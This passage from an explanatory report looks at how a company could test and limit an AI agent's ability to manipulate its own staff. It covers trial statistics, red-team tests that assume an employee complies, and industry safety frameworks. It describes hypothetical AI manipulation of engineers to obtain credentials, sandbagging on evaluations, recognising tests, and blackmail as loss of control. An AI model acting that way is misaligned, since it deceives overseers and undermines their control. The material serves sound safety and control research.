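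Better simulations are possible. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) introduces a simulated person with an explicit set of beliefs that it updates after every message. The simulated person scored 81 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 64 for ordinary language models. However, the experiment concerned changes in belief, and in the persuasion experiments on petitions, an AI's effect on opinions did not predict its effect on actions. To simulate an engineer deciding whether to issue a credential, the company would need data on real engineers making that decision.

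A simulation would also need to capture unusual people, because it could match the average employee and still leave out the one person in 300 who would agree to almost anything. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares the whole range of behaviour by sorting real and simulated users into groups with similar habits.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the main conclusions hold. The payroll company, for example, could try thousands of attacks on simulated staff and test only the most successful few on volunteers.

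### Why trials cannot rule out rare failures

In the earlier example, each conversation had a 1-in-10,000 chance of leading to a harmful step. Suppose the company runs n independent trials and nobody takes such a step. If the true rate is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

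The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 99% confidence, the number is about 4.6. The table shows how many trials without a failure the company would need to support different claims.

| Claim | Confidence | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is below 1 in 100 | 95% | 300 |
| The rate is below 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| The rate is below 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 4,600 |
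| The rate is below 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 30,000 |
| The chance of any failure in 2,000 conversations is below 1% | 95% | 600,000 |

The 99% row is the standard that Dassanayake and colleagues suggest for each test task.

If each conversation lasted 14 minutes, as was typical in the experiment with champion debaters, 30,000 of them would take 7,000 hours. If there were a single failure, the company would need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim. The healthcare phishing trial had more than 19,500 participants, which is very large for an experiment on staff. But even if each of them had received one request and refused it, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been about 1.5 in 10,000.

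The trials must also be independent. The payroll company has only 300 employees, so it would have to test each one 100 times. They would soon recognise the test, and someone who refuses once will probably refuse again. If repeat trials added no information, the company would in effect have only 300 trials and could claim only that the rate was below 1%.

Finally, the limit applies only to the attacks the testers used. An agent that learned from each refusal, or waited for an engineer's last hour before a holiday, could succeed much more often.

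### Assuming that someone complies

The company can avoid estimating how persuasive the agent is by assuming it has already persuaded a particular person. Testers give the agent whatever that person could give it, and the red team tries to cause harm from there. This test needs no human participants, so the company can repeat it as often as it likes.

Suppose the safeguards stop 99% of attacks when nobody helps the agent, but only 60% when the infrastructure engineer has given it a permanent administrator credential. An attack through the engineer then succeeds at most 40% of the time, however persuasive the agent is. Staff training would not lower that limit, because the test assumes the training has failed. The company could lower it by restricting what the engineer can give away. If the engineer could issue only credentials that expire the same day, and the safeguards stopped 97% of attacks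 by an agent with one of those, the limit would fall to 3%.

The table gives similar limits for other people at the company.

| Person assumed to comply | Limit on their authority | What the red team tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Cannot turn off approval for commands that touch live data | Attacks in which all other commands run without approval |
| Security analyst | Can clear one alert at a time, but cannot silence a whole type of alert | Attacks in which the analyst clears everything, and only a colleague's spot checks remain |
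| Engineering manager | Can relax the checks for one team for one month | Attacks during that month, under the weaker checks |

Defaults can also limit a person's power. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff from several teams receive an alert when the company's monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary during training or testing. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An undecided reviewer therefore delays the activity, but one who is wrongly convinced that the alert is false could still let an attack continue.

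Requiring a second person's agreement can turn an impossible measurement into a practical one. The chance that two engineers both accept a harmful request is

P(A accepts) × P(B accepts, given that A has accepted).

If the company can show that each of these is below 1 in 100, the chance that both accept is below 1 in 10,000. This takes about 300 clean trials for each engineer's role, or 600 in total, where measuring the combined rate directly would take 30,000. (To be 95% confident of both results together, the company would need about 370 trials for each role.)

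In the trials for B's role, participants have to see that a colleague has already approved the request, since that may be why a real engineer would stop checking. The testers should also use the requests most likely to convince A. Otherwise they would measure B's response to requests that would never reach B.

Requiring a colleague's agreement may delay an engineer handling an outage at three in the morning, so the company would probably want an emergency override that alerts several people. Limits also make the agent less useful if it often has to wait for new credentials.

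The company also has to decide how many people to assume will comply. No deployment is safe if everyone complies, because somebody can always change the rules, even if only the person who owns the company's cloud account. For the eight roles described earlier, testing each role alone takes eight tests, and testing every pair takes another 28. Testing every pair of the 300 employees would take 44,850. A sensible starting point might be to assume that any one role complies for ordinary systems, and any two for the bank details.

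Assuming the worst about employees doesn't show which of them are vulnerable, so the company may spend money protecting against someone who would never have agreed to help the AI. This approach also covers only the actions the testers thought of. An engineer who can't issue a permanent credential might still copy the data into an email, which a drill could reveal but a test on paper would not.

### How the results enter a safety case

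Dassanayake and colleagues describe three ways a company could argue that its AI will not cause unacceptable harm by manipulating staff. The company could argue that the AI is unable to do so, that the safeguards would stop it, or that the AI would not try.

To show that the AI cannot manipulate people, the company needs direct evidence that it fails to do so in realistic tests with a wide range of people. Indirect evidence could show that the AI lacks an ability it would need, such as understanding its own situation, planning over a long period, or working out what other people believe. This evidence is weaker because the list of necessary abilities may be wrong. For example, an AI that plans poorly might still mislead someone in a short conversation.

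Testers also have to rule out sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. One check is to add random noise to the numbers that make up the model. A model that lacks an ability should get steadily worse, but one that is sandbagging may improve at first because the noise disrupts its sandbagging. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that no current method detects sandbagging reliably.

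They thought in 2025 that companies could still argue that the models of the time were unable to manipulate staff. That is much harder to argue now that AI has out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers, so a company would need strong evidence from its own setting to make that claim about a current model.

The argument that safeguards would stop the AI rests on a control evaluation that includes people or stand-ins for them. The company has to show that the test is at least as hard on its safeguards as the deployment would be. So the red team has to be at least as good at manipulation as the AI, and the people in the test have to be at least as easy to influence as the most susceptible employee. Volunteers and simulated staff can rarely meet that second requirement. Testers can meet it by assuming that a person will always comply, which is a strong reason to make that assumption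 wherever a mistake would be catastrophic.

To argue that the AI would not try to manipulate people, the company could create simulated workplaces with a tempting target, such as an invented employee who controls access to important files. Testers would check whether the AI attempts manipulation without being told to, and would count failed attempts too. Records from training could also show that manipulative behaviour became rarer as the developer penalised it. Both kinds of evidence are unreliable if the AI can recognise a test, as several models in AISI's simulated exercises often did. Dassanayake and colleagues would use this evidence only to support the other arguments.

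For the payroll company, the safety case would probably rest on its safeguards. The company could claim, for example, that no single employee can give an agent more than a 3% chance of copying the bank details. Its evidence would be the red team's results for each role, plus drills showing that staff cannot get around the limits in practice. The company would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model, the permissions or the review budget.

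### What laws and company frameworks require

Laws and company policies mention manipulation, but mostly as something that people do to the public with an AI's help.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a critical level for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, leading to severe harm. Google calls this level exploratory and classes it as misuse, defined as harm by "threat actors" who use the model. The framework requires Google to judge that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before it releases such a model, but not before it uses one internally. Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026) reports that this version, published in April, was still the newest in late September. The contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October,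 also place harmful manipulation under misuse and treat loss of control separately.

Another part of the framework comes closer to addressing influence on staff. Google will also assess the risk from high-risk internal use if a model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. A model that persuaded an employee to stop monitoring it could fit this definition, but the definition does not mention persuasion or staff. The framework also recommends background checks and insider risk teams to protect model weights, though a background check would not catch an engineer who helped a model unwittingly.

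OpenAI tracked persuasion as a dangerous ability in its Preparedness Framework until April 2025. The updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three others: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the update, with some praising its clearer categories and greater attention to threats such as models evading safeguards.

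OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Only the Model Spec could directly apply to a model influencing OpenAI's staff, and a control evaluation has to assume that a hostile model would ignore it.

Harmful manipulation appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian law and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public opinion. OpenAI has set no capability levels for this risk and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

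The same document defines loss of control to include evading a developer's controls, as well as autonomous conduct that would be extortion if a person did it. Blackmailing an engineer would therefore count, at least if the harm were severe enough. The document does not mention a model honestly arguing for wider permissions, although OpenAI applies the framework to some internal uses where a model might get around oversight. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework because its newest models required a broader approach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, lists alignment tests and close monitoring as the safeguards for internal deployment.

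The EU code describes harmful manipulation as targeting either large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. An employee who controls access to a powerful model could reasonably count as one of those decision-makers, but the code does not name a developer's own staff.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. The payroll company's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, and the article does not require anyone to test whether a hostile AI could influence its overseers. For remote biometric identification, however, it does limit a single person's authority. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified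 it.
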